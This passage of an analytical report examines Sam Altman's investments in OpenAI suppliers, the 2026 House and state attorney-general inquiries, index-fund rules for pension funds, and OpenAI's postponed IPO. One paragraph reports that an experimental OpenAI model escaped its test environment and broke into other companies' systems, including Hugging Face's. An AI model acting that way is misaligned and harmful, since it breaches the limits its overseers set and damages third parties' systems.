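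The worry with Reddit and Cerebras is that OpenAI might pay a supplier too much. With Retro, which OpenAI supports with computing resources, the worry is that OpenAI might charge too little. Computing power is scarce and expensive, so a discount would transfer value to Retro's owners, including Altman, who has invested $180 million in the company, even if no money changed hands. A discount could also have an innocent explanation. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models can help biologists, and a research company willing to experiment could be a useful partner even at a low price.

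Wallstreetcn claims that the partnership drove up Retro's valuation because the association with OpenAI attracted investors. This is plausible, but the article's only support is the $258 million figure, which could also reflect Retro's scientific progress or general enthusiasm for the field. No published account describes Altman's part in setting the terms. To assess the arrangement, OpenAI's audit committee would need to know what Retro paid and what other biology companies paid for the same help.

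### Greg Brockman's overlapping interests

Greg Brockman would be a natural choice to take over a deal from which Altman had recused himself, but he has had his own interests in Cerebras and Helion. Unlike Altman, he also owns a large stake in OpenAI. He testified that he had invested none of his own money to get that stake, worth nearly $30 billion, the AP (2026) reported. At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, that is about 3.5% of the company. If OpenAI overpaid a supplier by $100 million, he would bear about $3.5 million of the loss through his shares, and he would come out ahead only if he owned more than about 3.5% of the supplier.

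This gives Brockman a much better reason than Altman has to bargain hard on OpenAI's behalf. It is a weaker safeguard against agreements that cost OpenAI very little but impress a supplier's other investors, because those would barely reduce the value of his OpenAI shares. The long option on Helion's electricity could be one such agreement.

Musk's side could also compare Altman's wealth with Brockman's. Brockman became one of the world's richest people through OpenAI, while Altman's known gains from its growth came mostly through other companies. Brockman's route is more usual for a founder and easier for outsiders to follow, because they need to know only his shareholding and OpenAI's valuation. To follow Altman's, they need to know who owns many private companies and the terms of each one's business with OpenAI.

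### Stoke Space, a company that was not on the list

The exhibit listed only companies that had done business with OpenAI, so it left out proposals that never led to a deal. One of these involved Stoke Space, a rocket maker in Kent, Washington. According to GeekWire, the Journal reported that Altman approached the company in the summer of 2025 about working with OpenAI on data centres in space. He owns part of Stoke through his family office, the firm that manages his private investments.

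OpenAI had some commercial reason to look for a rocket maker, since it would hardly want to depend on Musk's SpaceX if it wanted data centres in orbit. But this doesn't explain why the alternative should be a company in which its chief executive had invested.

Altman's influence is clearer here than at Cerebras or Stripe, because he is said to have made the approach himself. But no deal followed, so there was no contract to raise the value of his shares. Public reporting on the approach has not given the size of his stake, so how much he might have gained is unknown.

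Shopifreaks' *A WSJ report finds Sam Altman sought OpenAI investment in companies* (2026) adds that some OpenAI employees and directors were unaware of the Stoke and Helion proposals or uncomfortable with them. Directors who were unaware of a proposal could not object to it or judge whether Altman's personal interest was shaping OpenAI's plans.

Recusal as Altman defined it in court would not have applied at any point in the talks with Stoke. But the talks were at an early stage, and chief executives talk to many companies without asking the board first. Altman could fairly say that he would have disclosed his stake before OpenAI committed any money.

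### How many of Altman's investments overlap with OpenAI

The nine companies in the exhibit are a small part of what Altman has owned. In 2024 the Journal counted hundreds of startups in his portfolio, worth at least $2.8 billion in total, according to Quartz. The Journal identified more than 80 companies in a new investigation published in June 2026, many of them in computing, energy and biomedicine. At least 10 had made or were discussing deals with OpenAI, according to Wallstreetcn's summary of the investigation.

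The two investigations probably counted different things, such as every startup Altman had ever backed in one case and the holdings that reporters could trace in the other. The drop from hundreds to about 80 therefore does not mean that he had sold most of his investments. The Journal's figure of at least 10 is compatible with the nine shown in court, because the Journal included companies that had only negotiated with OpenAI.

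Ten out of 80 is one in eight, but that proportion may be inflated because reporters looking for conflicts of interest are more likely to trace companies that deal with OpenAI. If Altman has stakes in 400 companies and only 10 have dealt with OpenAI, the proportion is 2.5%. To judge whether the overlap is due to chance, it would also help to know how many comparable startups without Altman's money have obtained business from OpenAI.

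Altman invested in the fields he thought would matter most, then built a company that needed what those fields produce. This is a fair defence against the charge that he planned it all for his own profit. It is less reassuring about the future, because OpenAI will probably have dealings with more of the companies in which he already owns shares as it expands into energy, medicine and consumer devices.

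## The inquiries by House Republicans and ten state attorneys general

Republican officials began asking about Altman's investments in the second week of May 2026, during the trial. James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman on Friday 8 May to ask how OpenAI handles conflicts of interest. The committee put the letter on its website the following Monday. On Tuesday 12 May, the day Altman testified, ten state attorneys general wrote to Paul Atkins, the chairman of the SEC, to ask the agency to make sure that OpenAI told investors about such conflicts.

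Both letters relied on The Wall Street Journal's reporting about Altman's efforts to have OpenAI back companies he partly owned, so neither independently confirms that reporting.

### What Comer asked for

Comer asked for a briefing by 22 May from OpenAI's chief legal officer, general counsel or another officer responsible for the audit committee that reviews conflicts of interest. By the same date, he also wanted all documents and communications since 2015 about that committee, and every current and past conflict-of-interest policy for directors and officers.

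Comer did not ask Altman to testify, and OpenAI could have met the first request in his letter by sending a lawyer. Wieder correctly called the letter a request for information in the Los Angeles Times article *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts*. Some other news outlets described it as an order to appear before Congress. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO*, for example, says that Comer demanded that Altman testify by 22 May.

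The letter was also not a subpoena, which is a legal order to testify or hand over documents. The House can hold someone who defies a subpoena in contempt, but a company that ignores a letter risks bad publicity and perhaps a subpoena later. Comer reminded Altman that House rules allow the committee to investigate "any matter" at "any time".

Comer's request for documents was broad but left important gaps. He asked for everything relating to the audit committee, which would include its minutes. Those should show which of Altman's deals the committee reviewed and what he told it. But Comer did not ask for a list of Altman's holdings or for OpenAI's contracts with the companies Altman had invested in. He also did not ask directly for anything Altman wrote when he reportedly proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion, the fusion company in which Altman owns about a third. If that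 proposal never reached the audit committee, OpenAI could comply fully without handing over anything about it.

### Does the Helion proposal fit the committee's theory?

Comer wrote that the committee was investigating whether money from nonprofits was going into startups "to artificially inflate valuations". In the scheme he described, a charity would receive a donation, and then the charity or a company it controls would buy shares in a startup at a high price. If an executive of the charity already owned part of the startup, the new price would make his shares look more valuable at the charity's expense. Comer said the inquiry might lead to legislation on conflicts of interest and on auditing nonprofits and startups.

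The Helion proposal was his main example. He also pointed out that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has stakes in two startups that Altman backed and owns part of Altman's family fund. Through the fund, Brockman can profit from Altman's private investments even in companies he has not invested in himself.

The example is flawed because OpenAI turned down the investment, so it could not have inflated Helion's valuation. Comer called the deal "proposed" but did not mention that OpenAI had rejected it. Wieder described Altman's pursuit of a Helion deal as ongoing, which seems to confuse the share purchase with OpenAI's agreements to buy electricity.

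The money also probably would not have come from donors. Altman testified that Musk's $38 million was 28% of the nonprofit's funding between 2015 and 2020. If that is right, the total was about $136 million, less than a third of what Altman reportedly wanted OpenAI to put into Helion. OpenAI's business gets most of its money from investors and customers. The investment would have used their money, so Comer's concern about diverting "funds donated for charitable purposes" does not describe it well.

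If OpenAI had made the investment and Helion had then failed, the charity could still have lost about $130 million through its 26% stake. That possible loss is a better argument for treating the proposal as a matter of public concern, because it does not depend on tracing a 2016 donation into a fusion company.

Comer did not mention the chipmaker Cerebras, which might have been a better example. Unlike the Helion proposal, OpenAI's $1 billion loan to Cerebras actually committed money to a company in which OpenAI's executives had invested. But the loan is weak evidence that Altman enriched himself at the charity's expense, because OpenAI got good terms and Altman's stake was small.

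The rejected Helion proposal can still be useful to a congressional committee considering new laws. If OpenAI's audit committee stopped the investment, Congress could require other large nonprofits to have a similar committee. Otherwise, the case for stricter rules would be stronger. Whether OpenAI answered Comer's letter matters because an answer could help settle this question.

### The letter to the SEC

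Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, led the second effort. The attorneys general of Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Idaho, Iowa, Louisiana, Nebraska, Oklahoma and West Virginia joined him, according to the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*. All ten are Republicans, according to Montana Public Radio's *Briefs*.

The Wall Street Journal named only six of the ten states in *Sam Altman's Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI's IPO*, leaving out Alabama, Arkansas, Idaho and Oklahoma. The Decoder repeated the number. The Journal had seen a copy of the letter, possibly before the attorneys general of those four states had signed it.

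Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026) reports that the attorneys general asked for close scrutiny of OpenAI's registration documents. They mentioned an investigation only as a possible consequence if OpenAI failed to disclose what it should. Headlines, including that article's own, made the request sound more aggressive than it was.

Columbia Gorge News lists four things that they wanted in OpenAI's filings:

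- All of Altman's direct and indirect investments in companies that do business with OpenAI or may do so in future.
- Every deal in which Altman sought OpenAI's money or business for a company he had invested in, and how the board reviewed, approved or rejected it.
- The circumstances of his removal in November 2023, including the board's findings on his candour and on his failure to disclose investments, and what OpenAI has done about these problems since.
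- The arrangements for managing and disclosing his conflicts of interest after the IPO.

The request about deals is the most ambitious because it also covers proposals that failed. If OpenAI complied, investors could learn who suggested the Helion investment, who refused it and why. They might also learn about Altman's approach to the rocket maker Stoke Space, which never led to a contract.

The request about Altman's investments would be hard to comply with as written, because he owns stakes in hundreds of startups and OpenAI cannot know which will become suppliers or customers. Publishing all his substantial holdings and letting investors judge would be simpler. The request about 2023 assumes that the board made specific findings about undisclosed investments, but OpenAI's published summary of the WilmerHale review does not mention any.

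The attorneys general also told Atkins that the SEC "must not permit that apparent misconduct to persist if OpenAI goes public". An IPO review cannot ensure this, because the SEC checks whether a company has given investors the information they need, not whether it is well run. The SEC could press OpenAI to describe Altman's conflicts in detail, but it could not make him sell his Helion shares as a condition of the IPO. Investors who disliked what they read could refuse to buy or offer a lower price.

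### Self-dealing and Altman's lack of OpenAI shares

The attorneys general accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest" that had put OpenAI at significant risk. The conflicts are well documented, but the self-dealing is unproven. The attorneys general also used a more careful phrase, "apparent misconduct".

The claim of significant risk to the company is harder to support. OpenAI rejected the largest investment Altman reportedly proposed, and there is no published evidence that any completed deal caused it a serious loss. West Virginia's attorney general, J.B. McCuskey, went further in his own statement and talked about protecting pension money from fraud. Fraud requires deliberate deception, and the published extracts from the letter contain no accusation that Altman deliberately deceived anyone.

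Their second argument was about incentives. Altman has no direct stake in OpenAI, so "his personal financial interests have only limited alignment with OpenAI's financial performance", they wrote. Forbes, in *Republicans Investigate Sam Altman's Personal Investments For Conflicts Of Interest* (2026), estimated his fortune at about $3.5 billion and attributed all of it to stakes in other companies. (Reuters cited a Forbes estimate of $4 billion.)

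This is the stronger of the two arguments because it relies on facts that Altman does not dispute, and it would apply even to an honest chief executive. But it leaves out how Altman's other investments depend on OpenAI. If OpenAI collapsed, its right to buy Helion's electricity would be worth little to Helion, and Cerebras would lose a customer with a contract worth more than $20 billion. Altman therefore has financial reasons to want OpenAI to survive and grow.

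Those reasons do not make Altman want OpenAI to bargain hard with its suppliers. His interests match those of OpenAI's shareholders most on growth and least on what the company pays for energy and computing.

### Would pension funds have to buy OpenAI shares?

Knudsen was particularly worried about public pensions. Many pension funds invest in index funds, which hold every company in a stock market index in proportion to its market value. If an index adds OpenAI, funds that track it must buy the shares whatever their managers think of Altman. For this reason, the attorneys general said state pension funds would likely be "forced buyers".

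The Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund (2026), which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, shared this worry. On 28 May it wrote to S&P Global to oppose easier entry to its indexes for very large companies. It argued that retirees depend on index providers for diversified benchmarks, "not speculative instruments they can gamble on". The letter was about large IPOs in general.

Whether a fund must buy depends on which index it tracks. When the attorneys general wrote, the rules were changing because SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public.

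Three rules would delay OpenAI's entry to the S&P 500 stock index. A company must normally have traded publicly for 12 months. It must also have made a profit both over the past year as a whole and in the latest quarter, and at least 10% of its shares must be available to the public. On 30 April S&P Dow Jones Indices, which runs the index, opened a consultation on cutting the wait to six months and dropping the other two requirements for companies worth more than about $112 billion, Fortune (2026) reported on 2 June.

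On 4 June S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) announced that it would not change the S&P 500 rules. Fortune (2026) reported two days later that very large companies without profits now face a long wait to join the index. OpenAI, which loses money, would have to become profitable first, and a pension fund that tracks only the S&P 500 would not have to buy its shares until then.

Other index providers made entry faster. From 26 May, FTSE Russell (2026) allowed large IPOs into its Russell US indexes after the fifth day of trading. Companies that do not meet its requirements for publicly available shares or voting rights can still qualify under certain conditions, so the OpenAI Foundation's special voting power would not necessarily keep OpenAI out. Since 1 May, the Nasdaq-100 has admitted very large new companies after 15 trading days, according to Invesco's *An evolving index for an evolving market*.

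| Index | Earliest entry for a very large new company | Must it be profitable? |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | After 12 months | Yes |
| Nasdaq-100 | After 15 trading days, if it qualifies through a Nasdaq listing | No |
| Russell 1000 | After 5 trading days | No |

SpaceX went through this process first. It listed on 12 June and was due to join the Russell indexes after the close of trading on 26 June, Asianet Newsable reported. The wait was longer than five days because SpaceX listed close to one of FTSE Russell's twice-yearly updates. FTSE Russell may add companies that list near an update on the update date instead, according to William Blair, an investment firm.

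The attorneys general were therefore right about funds that track the Russell indexes, and would probably be right about many that track the entire US market. According to Rallies, S&P's total-market indexes now accept a company with less than 10% of its shares available for public trading if those shares are worth at least a tenth as much as the index's 100th-largest company. OpenAI could reach that threshold, roughly $11 billion, by selling less than 2% of its shares.

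### How much a $10 billion pension fund would hold

Index providers weight a company only by its free float, the shares that the public can trade, so a company with a huge valuation can start with a small place in an index. SpaceX was aiming for a valuation of $1.75 trillion, but only about $70 billion of that, or 4%, was expected to count, according to The Star's *SpaceX set for fast entry into US, global indexes under new FTSE rules* (2026).

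Suppose a pension fund has $10 billion invested in an index fund that tracks the whole US stock market, which is worth roughly $70 trillion. If OpenAI listed at $852 billion with the same free float as SpaceX, the index would count about $34 billion of its shares. That is about 0.05% of the market, so the pension fund would hold about $5 million in OpenAI.

The holding would grow as employees and early investors became free to sell, but index providers generally leave out large strategic stakes. The OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft together owned about 53% of OpenAI in October 2025. If they kept that share, index providers would count no more than 47% of the company.

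| Share of OpenAI counted by the index | Value of those shares | Holding of a $10 billion pension fund |
|---|---|---|
| 4%, as with SpaceX at its listing | $34 billion | About $5 million |
| 47%, without the foundation and Microsoft | $400 billion | About $57 million |
| 100% | $852 billion | About $122 million |

A separate estimate for SpaceX gives a similar result for the early months. Quartz (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's calculation that quick entry into the S&P 500 would have made the funds that track the index, which hold $7.5 trillion, buy about $14 billion of SpaceX shares. At that rate, a $10 billion fund would have bought about $19 million. OpenAI's valuation is about half of SpaceX's, which suggests a purchase of about $9 million. The two methods make different assumptions, but both give less than 0.1% of the pension fund.

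These sums make it hard to accept the attorneys general's warning of "enormous financial risk" to pensions from Altman's dealings. If OpenAI had invested $500 million in Helion and lost it all, the loss would have been about 0.06% of OpenAI's value. Even with $57 million in OpenAI shares, the pension fund would have lost about $33,000.

A scandal could cost far more than the deal that caused it. If OpenAI's share price fell by half because Altman had to leave or regulators opened a serious case, the same pension fund would lose about $28 million. That is less than 0.3% of the fund, and a fund invested entirely in shares can gain or lose that much on an ordinary day. Most public pension funds also own bonds and property, so their exposure would be smaller than in this example.

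The forced-buyer argument is more convincing when applied to the price pension funds would pay. Index funds would have to buy within days of the IPO, when few shares are available, and other traders would know this in advance. The $14 billion of index-fund purchases estimated for SpaceX is a fifth of the $70 billion of shares expected to count towards its index weight. Purchases on that scale could push up the price just as pension funds were buying.

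But this problem would exist even if OpenAI's chief executive had no outside investments. It applies even more to SpaceX, which aimed for about twice OpenAI's valuation. Pension funds also have more choice than the word "forced" suggests, because their trustees decide whether to track an index and which one. A state that seriously distrusted Altman could pay a manager to run a version of the index without OpenAI, although this would cost more and its returns could differ from the market's.

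### The replies and the charge of partisanship

OpenAI did not immediately respond to questions from Bloomberg Law about the attorneys general's letter or from the Los Angeles Times about Comer's. The SEC does not appear to have commented publicly on the letter to Atkins.

The closest thing to a reply came at the trial on 11 May, when Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, testified that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his involvement in other companies, the Journal reported. Taylor's testimony is relevant because his board is responsible for approving deals in which Altman has an interest, but it does not resolve the complaint of earlier directors.

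Raw Story's *GOP zeroes in on Sam Altman for self-dealing* questions the Republicans' motives by contrasting their interest in Altman with their treatment of President Trump's family. According to Raw Story, Republicans refused to look into a $500 million investment by United Arab Emirates officials in the family's cryptocurrency business. They also did not investigate possible self-dealing over the $400 million aircraft that Qatari officials gave Trump for his presidential library, or his sons' investment in a Kazakh mining company that received a large US government loan.

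Raw Story misstates part of the case against Altman. It says the officials asked whether his deals had raised OpenAI's value, but they were concerned that OpenAI's involvement might raise the value of companies such as Helion. The mistake does not affect the comparison with the Trump family. It is fair to ask why the committee chose this matter, since it claims authority to investigate any matter at any time.

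Musk's political connections add to the suspicion that he was behind the letters. Comer supported his work at the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body Musk led in 2025, whose targets included nonprofits accused of fraud. The Journal noted that Musk's critics accuse him and OpenAI's other rivals of trying to turn regulators and the public against the company. Both letters arrived during his trial and repeated a charge his lawyers were making. But no published evidence shows that Musk asked for either letter, and the Journal's reporting gave officials a reason to act without him.

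Altman is also an unlikely target for a purely partisan attack. He gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund and has generally supported Republican efforts to write AI rules that suit the industry. The Journal described him and Musk as allies of the president.

The complaint also came from outside the Republican Party. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations, wrote to California's Democratic attorney general, Rob Bonta, about OpenAI's dealings with Cerebras. According to ArcaMax, the coalition called the executives' ties to the chipmaker "evidence of self-dealing". The coalition said in a July opinion article in Fortune (2026) that it had also urged the SEC to make OpenAI fully disclose its governance risks.

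The charge of partisanship is therefore a persuasive criticism of how Republicans choose their targets, but it does not weaken the evidence about Altman's investments, most of which came from a newspaper and a court exhibit.

### What had followed by December 2026

Comer's deadline of 22 May passed with no public sign of an answer. As of early December, there were no reports that OpenAI had briefed the committee or given it documents, or that Comer had issued a subpoena or called a hearing on Altman's investments. OpenAI may have cooperated privately, since companies often send material to congressional committees without announcing it. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the next one would have to decide whether to continue the inquiry.

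The SEC also took no public action in response to the attorneys general. Its staff could have questioned OpenAI about Altman without outsiders knowing, because the company filed its draft registration confidentially on 8 June. The SEC normally publishes such correspondence only after finishing its review, and OpenAI's decision not to list in 2026 may delay publication. That decision also means that no index fund has yet had to buy the shares. The Journal reported that the SEC has brought fewer enforcement cases against Wall Street under Atkins, which makes an aggressive response less likely.

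Officials took stronger action against OpenAI over matters other than Altman's investments. The 42-state subpoena that became public in June concerned possible harm to ChatGPT's users (The Next Web, 2026). Florida, which had signed the May letter, sued OpenAI that month after two shootings in which the alleged gunmen had reportedly asked ChatGPT questions while planning their crimes (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*).

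In August, attention turned to an experimental OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and broken into other computer systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) sent OpenAI a letter on behalf of several states, criticising it for failing to check that the environment was secure. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) followed with a subpoena on 24 August. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* that House Democrats had sent OpenAI 23 questions and wanted the heads of AI companies to testify under oath, although only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could make that happen.

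Florida, Iowa and Alabama had all signed the letter about Altman's investments. Florida and Alabama used a lawsuit and a subpoena against OpenAI within months, but there is no public record of any of the ten states using such powers to examine Altman's holdings. One reason may be that protecting consumers is a core part of a state attorney general's job, while reviewing a national share offering is mainly the SEC's. The states also had less reason to hurry once OpenAI postponed the IPO.

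## The planned stock market listing, from the $852 billion valuation to its postponement

OpenAI's $852 billion valuation comes from a funding round that closed on 31 March 2026, four weeks before the trial opened. Investors valued the company at $730 billion before the round and committed $122 billion. OpenAI (2026) announced the post-money valuation of $852 billion, which includes the new money, but some news outlets use the $730 billion figure.

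The choice of valuation affects how ambitious the IPO looks. Altman wanted OpenAI to list at $1 trillion. Quartz compared this with $730 billion and found a gap of nearly $270 billion, an increase of 37%. But OpenAI's value at listing would include the March investors' money, so the fairer comparison is with $852 billion, which gives an increase of about 17%.

The $852 billion valuation includes money that OpenAI may never receive. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, but $35 billion of that depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Without the $35 billion, the valuation would be $817 billion. The condition also gave OpenAI a reason to go public sooner, since an IPO would release Amazon's money in addition to what the company raised by selling shares.

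### The plan in May 2026 and the threat from Musk's lawsuit

Before filing any papers, OpenAI was aiming for a September listing at a valuation of more than $1 trillion, according to Outlook Business. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were to lead the sale.

OpenAI's leaders apparently disagreed about when to go public. Rolfes (2026), in *OpenAI*, an analyst note for the research firm PitchBook, writes that the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had favoured 2027 since October 2025. By the spring she was arguing that OpenAI needed more time because of its spending commitments and the burden of reporting as a public company, while Altman wanted to list in September. In April the two had dismissed reports of a split as "ridiculous", but their joint statement, quoted by Friedman in *OpenAI’s Q4 2026 IPO Might not Happen*, covers only their agreement on buying computing power.

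Musk's lawsuit threatened the listing because he wanted the court to undo the October 2025 conversion, which had created the ordinary shares OpenAI was preparing to sell. If the court had restored the earlier structure with its capped returns, the March investors would have had to renegotiate what they had bought, and OpenAI could not have told new buyers what a share entitled them to. Musk also wanted the court to remove Altman, who would have been the main person pitching the company to investors.

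A complete victory for Musk was unlikely, since the judge doubted she had the authority to grant what he wanted. But even a partial victory could have ruled out a September listing, because an appeal would probably have lasted well beyond that month, and banks are reluctant to sell shares in a company whose ownership a court may change.

The verdict of 18 May removed the immediate threat, and OpenAI announced its filing three weeks later. Musk's planned appeal still mattered for OpenAI's disclosures, because a company going public must describe significant lawsuits against it. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI flags reliance on Microsoft and compute as key risks* reports that OpenAI had told investors in an earlier document about its litigation with Musk's company xAI.

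### How a confidential S-1 works

On 8 June OpenAI announced that it had "recently submitted" a confidential S-1 to the SEC. Most news outlets give 8 June as the filing date, but OpenAI's *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) does not specify the day. The company said it expected the news to leak and had not decided when to list. It was the third large AI company to file confidentially, after SpaceX and Anthropic, according to the Associated Press' *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026).

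Filing confidentially lets a company deal with the SEC's objections in private. SEC staff send comments on the draft filing, and the company revises it, often several times. The company can abandon the IPO at this stage without disclosing its accounts to the public or its competitors.

If the company goes ahead, it must publish the S-1 at least 15 days before its road show, the round of meetings at which it offers the shares to investors. Fortune (2026) explains that the road show usually takes place one to two weeks before the IPO, so investors would have at least three weeks to read the document. The company must publish its earlier drafts at the same time. Readers could compare them to see whether OpenAI described Altman's conflicts of interest fully from the start or added details after the SEC's staff pressed for them.

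### What investors would learn about Altman's deals

Item 404 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's disclosure rules, covers related-party transactions, which are deals between a company and its executives, directors, large shareholders or businesses tied to them. A company must describe each deal worth more than $120,000 in which such a person has a material interest, even an indirect one. It must name the person, explain the connection, and give the approximate value of the deal and of the person's interest in it. An S-1 must cover deals from the last three full financial years and the current year, as well as any currently proposed.

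OpenAI's agreements to buy fusion power from Helion would test the rule. Altman owns about a third of Helion, so his interest is clearly material. The $120,000 threshold is low for an electricity contract. At an illustrative price of $50 per megawatt-hour, two days of output from one of Helion's planned 50-megawatt reactors would cost that much. OpenAI might argue that an option with no obligation to buy has no value to report, but leaving it out would be unwise given the scrutiny the company faces.

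Investors would probably learn how large Altman's stake is, roughly how much electricity OpenAI can buy and whether it paid for the option. Item 404 requires a company to describe its policy for approving such deals, say who applies it and identify any reported deal that did not go through the required review. OpenAI has kept its conflict-of-interest policy private, so outsiders would learn much more from these disclosures than they did from its one-line announcement in March 2024.

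They would not necessarily learn how much the agreements increased Altman's wealth. Under Item 404, his interest is his part of the money involved in the deal, regardless of profit or loss. If the option cost OpenAI nothing, his third would be zero, even if the contract added hundreds of millions of dollars to the value of his shares.

The rule also does not cover proposals that failed. Item 404 would not require OpenAI to disclose the $500 million investment in Helion that Altman reportedly suggested and the company rejected. The ten attorneys general went further than the rule by asking OpenAI to disclose such proposals. The SEC could still press for this information, because a company must include any important facts needed to keep the rest of its S-1 from misleading investors.

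An exemption for small stakes leaves a larger gap. A company generally does not have to report a deal with another business if the insider's only interest is a stake in that business and all the company's insiders together own less than 10% of it. Altman's stake in Reddit was 8.7% in early 2024. His stake in Stripe is probably below 1%, and his holding in Cerebras is very small. Unless other OpenAI insiders owned enough to bring the total to 10%, OpenAI could leave all three companies out of this part of the S-1, including Reddit, although Altman admits he took part in the talks for that deal. A reader who saw only Helion listed there might wrongly conclude that it was the only supplier he had invested in.

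The S-1 would also have to disclose Altman's pay, including any OpenAI shares. The board discussed giving him equity in 2024, but its chair, Bret Taylor, said at the time the directors had not discussed specific figures or made a decision. In October 2026 Altman still called his refusal of shares a mistake, which suggests he had not received any by then. OpenAI does not appear to have announced a grant since.

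### The figures that leaked in June

On 24 June The Information published details of OpenAI's accounts. On 31 March the company had no debt and less than $750 million of lease liabilities, and had spent only $46 million on capital projects in the quarter, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look*. But it had also committed to about $665 billion of purchases, mostly of computing power. The Next Web attributes these figures to OpenAI's financial statements, while Wallstreetcn attributes them to its IPO filing. Both may be right, because an IPO filing contains financial statements.

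Purchase commitments do not normally count as debt, because the supplier has not delivered anything yet. A company that agrees to buy electricity for ten years does not record ten years of bills on the day it signs. The Next Web's description of the $665 billion as "hiding off the books" is therefore too strong. Tech Newsday reports that OpenAI had already given investors the same estimate, for computing up to 2030, in the earlier document.

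The commitments are still alarming, at about 51 times OpenAI's 2025 revenue. OpenAI can meet them only if its sales grow enormously or investors keep providing money. The danger to shareholders also depends on how many of the contracts OpenAI could cancel or delay if neither happens.

The leak also showed how much OpenAI pays to related parties. They received about 72% of its cost of revenue, which is mostly the cost of running its AI models for customers. Wallstreetcn adds that they received 45% of all OpenAI's spending in the first quarter. It gives these figures in an article that calls OpenAI Altman's private cash machine, which could lead readers to think that the money went to his companies. (The summary above the article also says that the SEC is investigating, but the article itself mentions only the attorneys general's request for scrutiny.)

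The related parties were mainly large investors that also supply OpenAI, especially Microsoft, which owned roughly 27% of OpenAI after the restructuring. OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025, according to Rolfes. Altman's companies received far less. Helion had not delivered any electricity to OpenAI by the time of the trial. Cerebras's 2025 revenue from all its customers was about $510 million, or 3% of what OpenAI paid Microsoft.

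Buying from an investor creates a different conflict of interest. If Microsoft overcharged OpenAI by $100 million, it would receive the whole sum and lose about $27 million through its shares. But Microsoft does not choose OpenAI's directors or manage its staff, while Altman runs OpenAI, the buyer.

OpenAI also receives money from related parties. Wallstreetcn reports that they provided $758 million of its first-quarter revenue, 12 times as much as a year earlier. That is about 13% of the quarter's revenue, enough for investors to ask how much of OpenAI's growth comes from companies that profit when its valuation rises. OpenAI also paid for $488 million of computing power with its own shares.

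### How much money OpenAI was losing

Reports of OpenAI's 2025 losses range from $8 billion to $38.5 billion because they use different measures. Quartz gives revenue and net loss, and Rolfes gives operating loss and cash burned.

| OpenAI in 2025 | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $13.1 billion | Sales |
| Cash burned | About $8 billion | Cash spent beyond what the business brought in |
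| Operating loss | About $21 billion | Also counts costs that OpenAI did not pay in cash |
| Net loss | $38.5 billion | Also counts accounting charges, largely connected with the restructuring |

The cash figure best shows how soon OpenAI would need more money, and the operating loss best shows whether its business covers its costs. The net loss is the least informative about the business, although it would probably get the most headlines if OpenAI published its S-1.

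OpenAI burned $3.7 billion on revenue of $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Dey (2026) in *OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in first quarter of 2026, The Information reports*. It had $73 billion in hand, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI burned $3.7bn in the first quarter, The Information reports*. Rolfes cites company projections that it would burn about $27 billion in 2026 and $63 billion in 2027.

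If the $73 billion was the balance at the end of March, those projections would leave about $50 billion at the end of 2026, which would run out in the autumn of 2027. OpenAI probably had longer, because some investors were paying in instalments and it had an unused credit line of about $4.7 billion. It therefore did not need an IPO in 2026, but it could not wait for years without raising more money privately.

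This may explain why Rolfes seems to contradict himself. He writes in his note that nothing forced OpenAI to list, but in Morningstar's *What Happens if OpenAI Delays Its IPO to 2027?* he calls the company "under capital pressure today". He could mean that it had enough cash for the coming year but not for its longer plans.

### How the listing slipped to 2027

In the 8 June announcement, OpenAI warned that an IPO might "be a while" because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company. PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’* (2026) reported on 10 June that Altman had then told employees on Slack that he expected OpenAI to list "within the next year". He said the filing kept open the option of listing sooner, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering*. He also announced that employees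 could sell shares at $687.69 each, which reduced the pressure for an IPO because they could turn some of their shares into cash without one.

On 25 June The New York Times, citing three people involved in the discussions, reported that OpenAI was leaning towards listing in 2027. Advisers had offered Altman a choice between listing in 2027 at $1 trillion and listing sooner for less, and he called anything below $1 trillion a "nonstarter", according to The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion*. Shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell 13% in a day.

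Friar told staff in August that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027, or sooner if it kept growing fast, according to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026). Altman ruled out 2026 in an interview that Fortune published on 12 September. *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) calls this the first on-the-record confirmation.

By then OpenAI could no longer meet its original schedule. It had not published its S-1, which had to be public for 15 days before a road show of a week or two, so the earliest possible listing date was in October. By postponing, Altman was giving up the chance to list in the last three months of the year.

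### Why OpenAI postponed the IPO

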